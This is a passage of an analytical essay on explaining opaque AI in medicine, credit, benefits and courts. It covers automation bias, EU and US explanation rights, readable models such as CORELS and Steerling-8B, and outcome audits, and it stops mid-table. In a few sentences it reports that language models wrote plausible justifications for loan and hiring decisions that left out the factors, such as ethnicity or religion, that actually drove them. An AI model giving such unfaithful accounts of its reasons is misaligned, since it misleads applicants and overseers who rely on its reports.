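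Ibrahim and Hudson argue that patients deserve accountability as well as good average results, even if an opaque system would save more lives than a readable one. They think riskier uses should require more explanation. They would accept an opaque program that predicts missed appointments, but would require explanations and case-by-case audits for one used in emergency triage. They also want suppliers to share liability and provide the tools for an investigation.

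The argument for shared liability is strong, because it makes little sense to hold a doctor solely responsible for a recommendation that she could not examine and that the supplier will not discuss. The claim about design is weaker, because the imagined case mixes opacity with secrecy. If the supplier cooperated, investigators could rerun the woman's record with a faster heart rate, or without the confusion, and see how the score changed. This would give her a truthful account of what the score depended on, though it would not reveal the model's reasoning.

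Ibrahim and Hudson partly recognise a problem with their standard. To name the main features behind a large network's output, a hospital would normally use SHAP or LIME, which they warn can be unstable and unfaithful. A hospital that passed on a wrong attribution would mislead the patient while trying to be candid. The third part of the standard avoids this problem, since a hospital can measure how often a system fails for patients on beta-blockers without looking inside it.

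Ibrahim and Hudson's argument also relies on automation bias. They cite the pathology experiment as showing that experts overturned correct readings "under acute time constraints", but the experts did so equally often with no time limit. Reducing time pressure in an emergency department would therefore not necessarily remove the problem.

*Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews with 22 health workers, 17 of whom feared that AI would be confidently wrong. A consultant surgeon explained that a junior doctor's mistake usually shows, for instance in a missed examination or "the uncertainty in their voice". An AI's mistake carries no such signs, and a junior may not feel able to question it.

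### Judgement as a guide to opaque systems

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a person can use an opaque system responsibly without understanding how it works. Their main example is the military, but they mean the argument to cover other fields too, such as medicine. Experienced people often see what matters in a situation without applying a rule, and Wood and Rebera propose that such people apply this ability to the system itself. Similarly, a good animal handler cannot inspect an animal's reasoning but learns to read the signs of what it is about to do.

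One proposal is to leave an opaque system switched off unless it clearly improves matters. On this view, judgement is a limited resource that tiredness and stress use up, so a commander who faces attacks on several fronts should first look for help from colleagues or predictable machines. She should hand a task to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making all her critical decisions. If she still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day, she delegated too much.

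Wood and Rebera argue that the same rule helps people keep their skills, because a person who delegates only at her limit keeps practising. They concede that the rule works less well for a task that people always delegate first. They answer the objection that some people lack the necessary judgement by saying that superiors should take the decision away from those people, as officers already do.

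Some evidence supports the view that experience helps professionals judge outputs they cannot check. Experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the trained clinicians in the autism study resisted wrong advice better than the trainees did, although the numbers were tiny. But a handler learns to read a dog because she soon sees what it does. Without such feedback, people can become more confident in their intuition without becoming more accurate. The breast radiologists rarely found out whether they had been right to ignore their tool, and a caseworker may never hear what happened to a claim she let through.

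Their rule for delegating also has a drawback, because it tells people to turn to opaque systems when they are close to exhaustion. Pathologists likewise relied more on the AI when they were short of time. The commander might avoid this problem by deciding in the morning, while she is fresh, which tasks to hand over and within what limits. A doctor who reaches the end of a night shift without such a plan is poorly placed to notice that a score looks wrong.

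### Changes to working practice

The most popular remedy is for professionals to record their own view before seeing the output, which Hatherley and colleagues recommend in their defence of explanations. A person who has written down an answer at least knows when the output conflicts with it. However, the hospital's radiologists all formed their view first, and two of the three departments still made little use of their tools. The pathologists recorded their estimates two weeks in advance and still overturned 38 correct ones. The habit may well reduce automation bias, but neither study compared this order of work with the reverse, so these results do not show by how much.

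Other changes have had mixed results:

- **More time.** With no countdown, the pathologists' mistakes were smaller but no rarer.
- **A bias test beforehand.** Some of the résumé reviewers first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link race with social status. They then chose Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often, though no single comparison was statistically significant. There was no clear sign that they followed the AI any less closely.
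- **Training and experience.** Leroy and colleagues cite research in which certified training and experience as a doctor reduced agreement with wrong advice without eliminating it.
- **Showing uncertainty.** They also cite evidence that people trust a prediction more appropriately when the system displays how uncertain it is.

An organisation can also change how much work it takes to accept or overrule a tool's output. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that professionals might investigate more if they had to explain why they overruled a tool. But if only overruling required an explanation, a busy caseworker could avoid the paperwork by agreeing. The council policy that forbade officers to lower a claim's risk grade went further by ruling out one kind of disagreement. Asking professionals to justify agreeing as well as overruling, at least for a sample of cases, would remove the incentive to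 agree, but it would take time that the breast radiologists, for example, did not have.

Some radiologists would rather avoid the conflict. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to separate the AI's role from the doctor's. The AI could gather background from the patient's records before the doctor interprets the scan, draft the report afterwards, or handle routine cases alone and leave the difficult ones to people. Under the last arrangement, no professional would see the AI's outputs for routine cases, so any systematic errors in them would go unchallenged.

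Almost all of this evidence comes from tools that do one narrow task. The researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, whose company makes a system that looks for many conditions at once, says in Radiology Today that such general models "might completely change this equation". A doctor can question a language model about its answer, which she could not do with a circle on a scan. But she would then have to judge the model's fluent reply as well as its original output, and the loan and hiring studies found that such replies often leave out what changed the decision.

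## What the law lets people demand to know

People who lose out from a decision cannot get an explanation from the model either, but in some cases they can legally demand one from the organisation that used it. The leading EU ruling on what that explanation must contain arose from a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month.

### A phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a new or extended contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The bureau went to court. According to the Court of Justice of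 the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the bureau had told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued that any further information was a trade secret.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused to do so because it thought the bureau had met its duty, although the bureau had sent CK nothing further. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau owed her. The expert listed four things:

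- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value the bureau gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value.

The expert also wanted the bureau to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The score the bureau disclosed showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false. It reasoned that if nobody could verify such information, a company could send people anything.

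### What the EU court required

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation". Scholars had long disagreed about this. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) notes that the regulation mentions an explanation only in its preamble, and some scholars thought people had just a limited right to be informed. The Court of Justice reasoned from the rule's purpose that people cannot properly use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

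The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises the standard in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The word "actually" calls for a faithful explanation.

The court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. SCHUFA's published table of twelve criteria might meet this standard, but several hundred boosted trees would not. A specialist could still use the formula to check whether the bureau's short explanation is true, which CK could not do from that explanation alone.

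The court also suggested that a company could give a counterfactual explanation, which says to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. The bureau might have told CK that she would have passed with two more years at the same address, if that was true. CK could test this by correcting the address record or applying again later. But the court said only that such an explanation "could" be appropriate, and its summary does not specify which changes a company should disclose, so a bureau could still pick a convenient one.

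If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. Reviewing the disputed information also gives the authority or court a chance to compare the company's explanation with the real calculation, though it needs someone who can understand the model.

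Some national courts had required less. Górski cites a ruling by Amsterdam's court of appeal that a company had to disclose only the general weights it applied across all cases. That now looks insufficient, because a person cannot learn from those weights how the company used her own data.

The EU court only interprets the law, so the dispute went back to the court in Vienna more than five years after CK first won.

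### When a score counts as the decision

CK's right depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let people put their case to a human and contest the decision.

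The word "solely" could have left people like CK without a remedy. The credit bureau could say that it only calculates scores and does not refuse anyone, and the phone company could say that it makes the decision but does not know how the score was calculated. The EU court addressed this problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21), ruling that the score itself is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

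An operator that rejects everyone below a certain score clearly meets this test, but one whose loan officer considers the score along with payslips and an interview may not. Between these cases, the answer depends on how people use the score in practice. The experiments on professional users suggest that they may follow advice more closely than they realise, so a signature on the refusal letter is poor evidence that a person made the decision.

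The test is also hard to apply to benefits. Suppose the caseworker with the score of 87 worked in an EU country. If she paused every claim above 80 without looking further, the claimant could argue, by the same reasoning, that the score had made the decision. If she opened the file and found a missing payslip, the office would reply that she had decided for herself. Dutch parents would probably have faced this reply, because the childcare model selected applications for staff to check.

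Their even more basic problem was that they did not know an algorithm had selected them. For decisions covered by Article 22, the GDPR requires organisations to tell people, without being asked, that automated decision-making exists. But an organisation that believes its staff make the decisions will not think it has to tell anyone.

### Rights that do not require full automation

Two newer EU laws omit the word "solely". The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits.

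| | Who must explain | When the right applies | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company or office responsible for the processing, which can be a credit bureau | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
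| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | A decision based on a listed system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the decision, and the main elements of the decision |

A loan applicant has the easiest task, because the directive applies even if a loan officer also looked at her file. She can also give the lender her view and ask for a review. The directive limits credit assessments to relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. This might help the man in Hesse who asked what his flat had to do with his finances, since he could now argue that the age of an address is not such a circumstance. However, the details depend on how each country has written the directive into its own law.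 CK would probably still need the GDPR, because paying monthly for a phone service is not normally credit.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it therefore does not cover credit scoring, where the directive applies. Article 86 matters more to job applicants and benefit claimants, whose cases usually involve a human decision.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

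In July 2026 the European Union postponed much of the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The main rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) now apply from 2 December 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the required standards by October 2026.

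The timeline lists 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation, but the regulation's text gives later dates. Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July as the date it took effect.

The regulation does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the regulation did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since then.

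A claimant may find Article 86 hard to use before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is postponed until then. An office could therefore argue that no system has this status yet. The claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

Another amended provision, Article 111, favours the office. For a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to suppliers and users only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The Act's outright bans apply regardless. Suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this means an employer who buys a candidate-ranking system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might never owe a rejected candidate an explanation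 under Article 86. A court could read the provision more narrowly, but a claimant who needs an answer this winter would be unwise to rely on that.

### What suppliers must tell the organisations that use their systems

The AI Act also helps professional users. Article 13 requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and to provide instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. Overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, though the experiments with pathologists and recruiters give little reason to expect that awareness alone will prevent it.

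As Górski notes, these duties apply between the supplier and the organisation and do not give the affected person an explanation. They could still give the caseworker information to pass on to a claimant. But both articles have been postponed, so from August 2026 to December 2027 an office may owe claimants an explanation under Article 86 while its supplier has no duty under the Act to provide the information the office needs.

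### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses a credit application to notify the applicant of the specific reasons, whether a committee, a points table or a neural network made the decision. Lawyers call this notification an adverse-action notice.

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, confirmed that the duty to give reasons for refusing credit also applies to lenders that use complex algorithms, which it called "black-box credit models" (CFPB, 2022). Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains that if a model is so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone, using the model may itself break the law. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) states that a lender cannot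 tick the closest reason on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if it is not the real one.

The bureau has since withdrawn both pieces of guidance, along with the rest of a batch of 67 documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* gives the date as 12 May 2025 and still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, and NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) adds that the bureau did not question the documents' content. Applicants no longer have the regulator's statement that complexity is no excuse, but they can still make the same argument from the Act, which continues to require specific reasons.

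A lender that uses a boosted model must also give specific reasons for its decision, and feature attribution is an obvious way to find them. But attribution methods often give different explanations for the same output, so two lenders with identical models could send the same applicant different reasons. Both notices would look specific, but at least one might omit the factor that mattered most.

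### Explaining without the evidence

These laws assume that the organisation can find out why its system produced an output, but current methods often cannot establish that reliably. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined which properties an explanation needs under European and partly German law on data protection, company managers' duties, product safety and liability. The requirements differed between fields, and existing methods did not fully meet those of any field. The methods fell short especially on correctness and on estimating how confident one can be in the explanation.

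The second shortcoming is that an applicant who receives a single letter cannot tell how likely another run or another method would be to name a different main reason for the refusal. The bank should know this before it writes that the main reason was income.

The organisation that must explain may also lack access to the model. Górski notes that one company may develop a system and another run it, and each may know little about the other's part because of technical problems, poor communication or trade secrecy. In CK's case, the phone operator refused the contract, but the bureau had the formula. Under the GDPR she could go to the bureau, but Article 86 and the American notice rule require the explanation from the organisation that makes the decision. A bank or employer that buys a system therefore needs a contract obliging the supplier to help explain individual cases.

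Courts do not always require an explanation of the model. Górski writes that in *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), an American case about the proprietary COMPAS reoffending score, the courts accepted the lack of an explanation because the decision had a separate rationale. This makes sense if the judge would have given the same sentence without the score, but the published rationale cannot show whether that is true.

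### Technical explanations and justifications

Górski does not think better attributions would solve the problem. He argues that technical explanations help developers find faults, but that sending them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" in which a company complies on paper and the consumer learns nothing useful. In his earlier experiments, lawyers saw text with highlights on the words that had most influenced an AI's classification. They were used to facts, evidence and arguments, and were unsure what to make of the highlights.

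His alternative is a justification, an argument that leads from the relevant facts, legal rules and contract terms to the decision. He points out that we expect a judge to give reasons that a higher court can examine, not to tell us which neurons fired. He compares a credit score to an expert's report, which does not bind a Polish court. Even if the court usually follows the expert, it cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank should have to explain why the score supports refusing a particular applicant.

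This would give many applicants a better letter. A bank might tell an applicant that the repayments would take 55% of her income and that its lending rules allow 40%. She could check both figures and ask for a smaller loan, which she could not do with a list of weights.

But the letter doesn't help her if the model in fact marked her down for her postcode, because she could ask for a smaller loan and be refused again with a new justification. The EU court's words "actually applied" seem to rule out such a letter. Górski also suggests that language models could write justifications, supported by logical rules from experts. That would be risky, because in the loan experiments models wrote sensible reasons that left out the applicant's religion or ethnicity.

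Technical explanations can also help people contest a decision. Górski himself mentions an applicant who learns that a model discriminates by age and uses this in court. A bank is unlikely to disclose such discrimination when it justifies a decision. An applicant needs the bank's stated reasons to argue her case, but she or a regulator may also need technical evidence to check whether those reasons were the real ones.

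### Correcting wrong data

A partial explanation can still be very useful if the data are wrong. According to the EU court, the right of access must, among other things, let people check that their data are correct and then have them corrected or erased. To check the data, a person needs to know which data the company used but not how much each item counted, so CK could notice a wrong date of birth without knowing the formula.

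In the SCHUFA example, recording a long-standing address as a new one would lower a person's score by 94 points, and she could spot the mistake from a list of her data alone. Even an unfaithful attribution might help if it happened to draw her attention to the incorrect entry.

This defence of partial explanations is convincing, but it covers only one kind of error. It does not help someone whose data are all correct but whose score is too low because the model learned from distorted records or predicts the wrong target. The Dutch parents' nationality was usually recorded correctly. They objected to its being used at all, which they could do only if they knew it had been used.

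### Explanations that discourage appeals

An explanation may also make people less likely to contest a decision, whether or not it was right. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announced an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, who asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

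Participants' intention to appeal averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale without an explanation, 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the explanation about the recommendation. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute much of the increase in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

Intending to appeal in an imagined case is different from paying a lawyer in a real one, and even with explanations, average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. But the two explanations differed little in their effect. A general description of how the AI worked produced 0.80 of the 0.93-point drop, although it gives people little basis for judging whether the court decided a particular case correctly. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from reassurance, and a person with good grounds for appeal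 could be reassured too.

A fall in appeals does not show that a court's or benefits office's explanations work. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 80 rightly and 20 wrongly, and half of each group would appeal without an explanation. A reassuring letter might reduce this to 30% of each group, or 30 appeals, 6 of them from people who were wrongly refused. A more informative letter might also lead to 30 appeals, but with 15 from people who were wrongly refused, because it helped them see the mistake. Appeals would fall from 50 to 30 either way, but 14 wrong decisions would go unchallenged with the first letter and only 5 with the second.

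*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues that explanations in court should help people contest decisions, because this corrects errors and respects their dignity. The Dublin experiment suggests that an explanation can make people feel respected without helping them find errors. To test whether it does both, researchers would have to include some wrong rulings and see whether an explanation made the people who received them more likely to appeal.

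## Readable models and outcome tests in place of explanations

An office that cannot get a reliable explanation from its model can instead use a model that people can read, so that nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Or it can keep the opaque model and test how its decisions turn out.

### Scores that fit on a card

A model fitted to data can be short enough to print on a card. An example in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again within three years. It adds one point for at least two earlier arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for an earlier arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older.

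| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. If one of those arrests belongs to somebody else with the same name, his score falls to 1 and his risk to 50%. He can work this out himself, even though a learning algorithm chose the five questions and the points.

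Another algorithm, CORELS, produces a short list of if-then rules. It searches for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. It found the best list of rules for records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

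Rudin compares the three-rule CORELS list with the commercial COMPAS score, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. The two had similar error rates on the Florida data. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a COMPAS questionnaire has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake, compared with about 3% for the three facts in the CORELS list. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current charge is. A judge who doesn't know this may assume that the score covers it, whereas anyone who reads the CORELS list can see what it leaves out.

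She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, because readers can then see how the model works without relying on a separate explanation that might misdescribe it. She proposes banning opaque models from certain decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require whoever introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems more workable, since buyers could see how much accuracy, if any, they gain from an opaque model, and no one would have to decide what counts as equal performance.

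Suppliers have reason to resist readable models, because they can't easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy. Some also argue that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score is hard to game, since the way to improve it is to become a better credit risk. That argument works for lending but less well for fraud, where someone who learns that a missing payslip raises the fraud score can forge one.

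### Adding up curves

Five questions may be too few for some tasks. An additive model allows more detail by giving each input its own curve and adding up the results. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) gives the formula for a common type, the explainable boosting machine:

E[y] = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for input zᵢ, and fᵢⱼ is a table for a pair of inputs that matter in combination. The model consists of many small decision trees, as the opaque boosted models do, but each tree may use only one input or one pair. The trees that use only rent therefore add up to a single curve that fits on a page.

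Suppose the caseworker's score of 87 came from such a model:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 20 |
| Rent | 18 |
| Recent move | 12 |
| Payslip missing, tenancy agreement present | 37 |
| Total | 87 |

If the payslip turns up and the table gives 0 points when both documents are present, the score falls to exactly 50. The table for the pair can also represent the rule that LIME and SHAP failed to explain, under which a file is flagged when exactly one document is missing. The four cells would be 0, 37, 37 and 0, and the caseworker could read all of them.

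The curves may still make no sense to an expert. If the old records happen to contain few errors at rents around £700, the rent curve will dip there, and perhaps nobody will know why. But the dip is visible, so somebody can ask about it or remove it.

A model also becomes harder to read as it grows. Twenty inputs give 20 curves and 190 possible pairs, and the 250 criteria in SCHUFA's old score would give more than 31,000 pairs. Programs keep only the most useful pairs, but each one adds another table for the reader to grasp. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. A long model can still give a short explanation of one decision, for example when only four of its 200 terms apply to a claimant. She could then check her own total, but she could not easily tell how the model treats other people.

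### Where readable models keep up

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, as many people assume, when the data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as income, age or number of arrests. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%. The bigger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. The Rashomon effect is another reason for optimism. If many different models fit the same records equally well, some of them may be simple.

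Later evidence mostly supports her view on tabular data. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as about as accurate as leading opaque methods. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that these machines ranked ahead of XGBoost on average across a public collection of datasets, though a ranking does not show how large the differences were. Adding combinations of more than two inputs improved accuracy further, but a table for three or four inputs is hard to draw. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 kinds of readable model, notes that most earlier benchmarks concentrated on general-purpose methods.

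In Thackshanaramana's comparison of explanations, logistic regressions, which are readable, were about three percentage points less accurate than tree-based models. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, that gap would mean about 3,000 more mistakes, which the lender would have to weigh against readability. Another kind of readable model, an additive model that fits a curve to each input, might have closed some of the gap.

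### Images and named concepts

A points list cannot work directly on a scan, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Concept bottleneck models try to solve this problem in two steps. In the example from *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025), a neural network first estimates whether a picture shows whiskers and a tail, and a simpler model then uses only those estimates to decide whether it shows a cat.

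A lung tool could similarly estimate a spot's size and how irregular its edge is, then add up points for each. A radiologist could check these estimates and, if the network had rated a smooth edge as irregular, correct the rating and get a new result. She still would not know why the network had made that error.

However, the model can use only concepts that someone has named. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that the model may be less accurate than an opaque one when the task depends heavily on concepts missing from the list. If early cancers differ in a texture that has no name, the lung tool will miss them. Developers can add a side channel for unnamed information, but then part of the decision is opaque again.

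The named estimates may also carry information that their names don't describe. For example, the number for "irregular edge" might be slightly higher for every scan with a particular hospital's mark, because that helped in training. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, describe this leakage and reduced accuracy as common problems. They limited how much information about the image could pass into the concepts, which improved all six kinds of concept model they tried. They compared these models only with the same models without the limit, so the results do not show that they matched opaque ones.

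### A language model built around named concepts

Free text is harder still, because nobody can list in advance everything a claimant's letter might mean. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) nonetheless built a language model around named concepts. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights, and the company Guide Labs has released it publicly.

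Before it scores the possible next words, Steerling-8B rewrites its final activations as a sum of concepts. More than 33,000 of these have names, such as "academic and commercial publishing". About 100,000 others have none, because the model formed them itself during training, and a remainder holds whatever is left over. The score for a word y is then

score(y) = Σ aᶜ · pᶜ(y) + r(y)

where aᶜ is how active concept c is, pᶜ(y) is how strongly that concept favours the word, and r(y) is the contribution of the remainder. If a concept for debt has an activity of 0.7 and favours "reject" by 3, it adds 2.1 to the score for "reject". This figure is exact, because the model itself adds it up to choose the word.

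To get the names, the researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped about 500 million tags into a library of concepts. Another model used the library to label the training text. Steerling-8B learned to predict both words and these labels, and its training discouraged it from relying on the remainder. In a blind test of 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted each concept's typical words. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

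Madsen and colleagues report these average test scores for Steerling-8B and for ordinary models of similar size:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B's developers describe it as within about 10% of comparable models on average, which is roughly right for the left-hand column. An office would use the version trained to follow instructions, which scored about a quarter below the average of the five models in that comparison. All of these models are small by current standards.

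The table does not show how much readability alone reduces performance, because the other models had between 2 and 16 times as much computing power for training. A fairer test trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. The layer made them slightly worse at predicting text, and the gap did not grow with scale. That is encouraging, but predicting text is a different skill from following instructions, where Steerling-8B was furthest behind.

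It is also unclear how much of an output passes through named concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reported that over 84% of each word's score came from concepts, and the later paper gives 89% after instruction training, but both figures include unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* found that unnamed concepts scored lower for coherence, typically 0.20 to 0.30, against 0.35 to 0.45 for named ones.

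For a lender, leakage is the bigger worry. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model would report that concept's contribution to the score correctly but under a misleading name. By their own measure, the named and unnamed concepts overlapped more after instruction training. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. In the janitor's case, such a model might show that a concept for fraud pushed it towards "reject", but not why that concept became active when the application described him as Caucasian.

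Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that where language models are already in place, an office can no longer choose a decision tree instead. He proposes using the language model to read the documents and a Bayesian network to make the decision. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as employment status, income and residency, with stated probabilities for how each depends on others. Experts would set it up in advance. A refused claimant could then challenge one variable or one link in the diagram, and the office could recalculate the result.

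This design seems the most practical for a benefits office, because eligibility mostly depends on facts already specified in law. It is still only a proposal, and Leonelli accepts that the step from text to variables is unsolved. A language model that misreads a payslip would put the wrong income into a readable calculation, though the claimant could at least see the wrong figure. If a readable network can make the decision, the choice that Leonelli considers closed was partly open.

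### Readable and still unfair

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a rule with only three criteria to decide which students' grants to check. The rule gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Anyone at the agency could have read the rule in a minute, but for over ten years no one noticed that it put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage. DUO used it to score more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

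None of the three criteria mentions origin, so nobody could see the effect just by reading the rule. Detecting it required figures on how many students of each background met the criteria, which the first audit, in 2023, got from the national statistics office. Nobody fitted this rule to data, but a short list of criteria from a learning algorithm could have the same flaw.

### Trusting results without a mechanism

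In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended the use of opaque systems in medicine. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors could rely on these drugs because they could check the results. London argued that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so evidence that a system is accurate can matter more than an explanation of how it works.

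Under reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people are justified in believing a thermometer's reading without knowing how the thermometer works. Juan Durán and others have applied this idea to computer models, treating systematic testing and a record of past successes and failures as signs of reliability.

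Judging a tool by its reliability requires deciding how broadly to describe the process that has to be reliable, which philosophers call the generality problem. A diagnostic tool might be right for 85% of all patients but only 60% of one group. For a patient in that group, the process is fairly reliable if described as "the tool reading a scan", but not if described as "the tool reading a scan from a patient like this". A single accuracy figure is therefore little justification for trusting an output until someone has broken it down by group.

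The comparison with drugs is also weaker outside medicine. A patient who takes aspirin accepts some risk for her own likely benefit, and she can refuse. An honest claimant whose payment stops because of a fraud score did not agree to be scored, and she gains little from the score's good record with other people's claims. Good results may justify using the score to choose which claims to check, but they do not by themselves justify leaving her without money during the check.

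### Error rates by group

An outcome audit starts from cases where somebody has established the right answer independently of the model. The auditor then counts the mistakes for each group. Suppose staff have fully checked 1,000 claims from each of two groups, including the claims that the model did not flag:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 200 | 100 |
| Claims the model flagged | 200 | 100 |
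| Flagged claims with an error | 120 | 60 |
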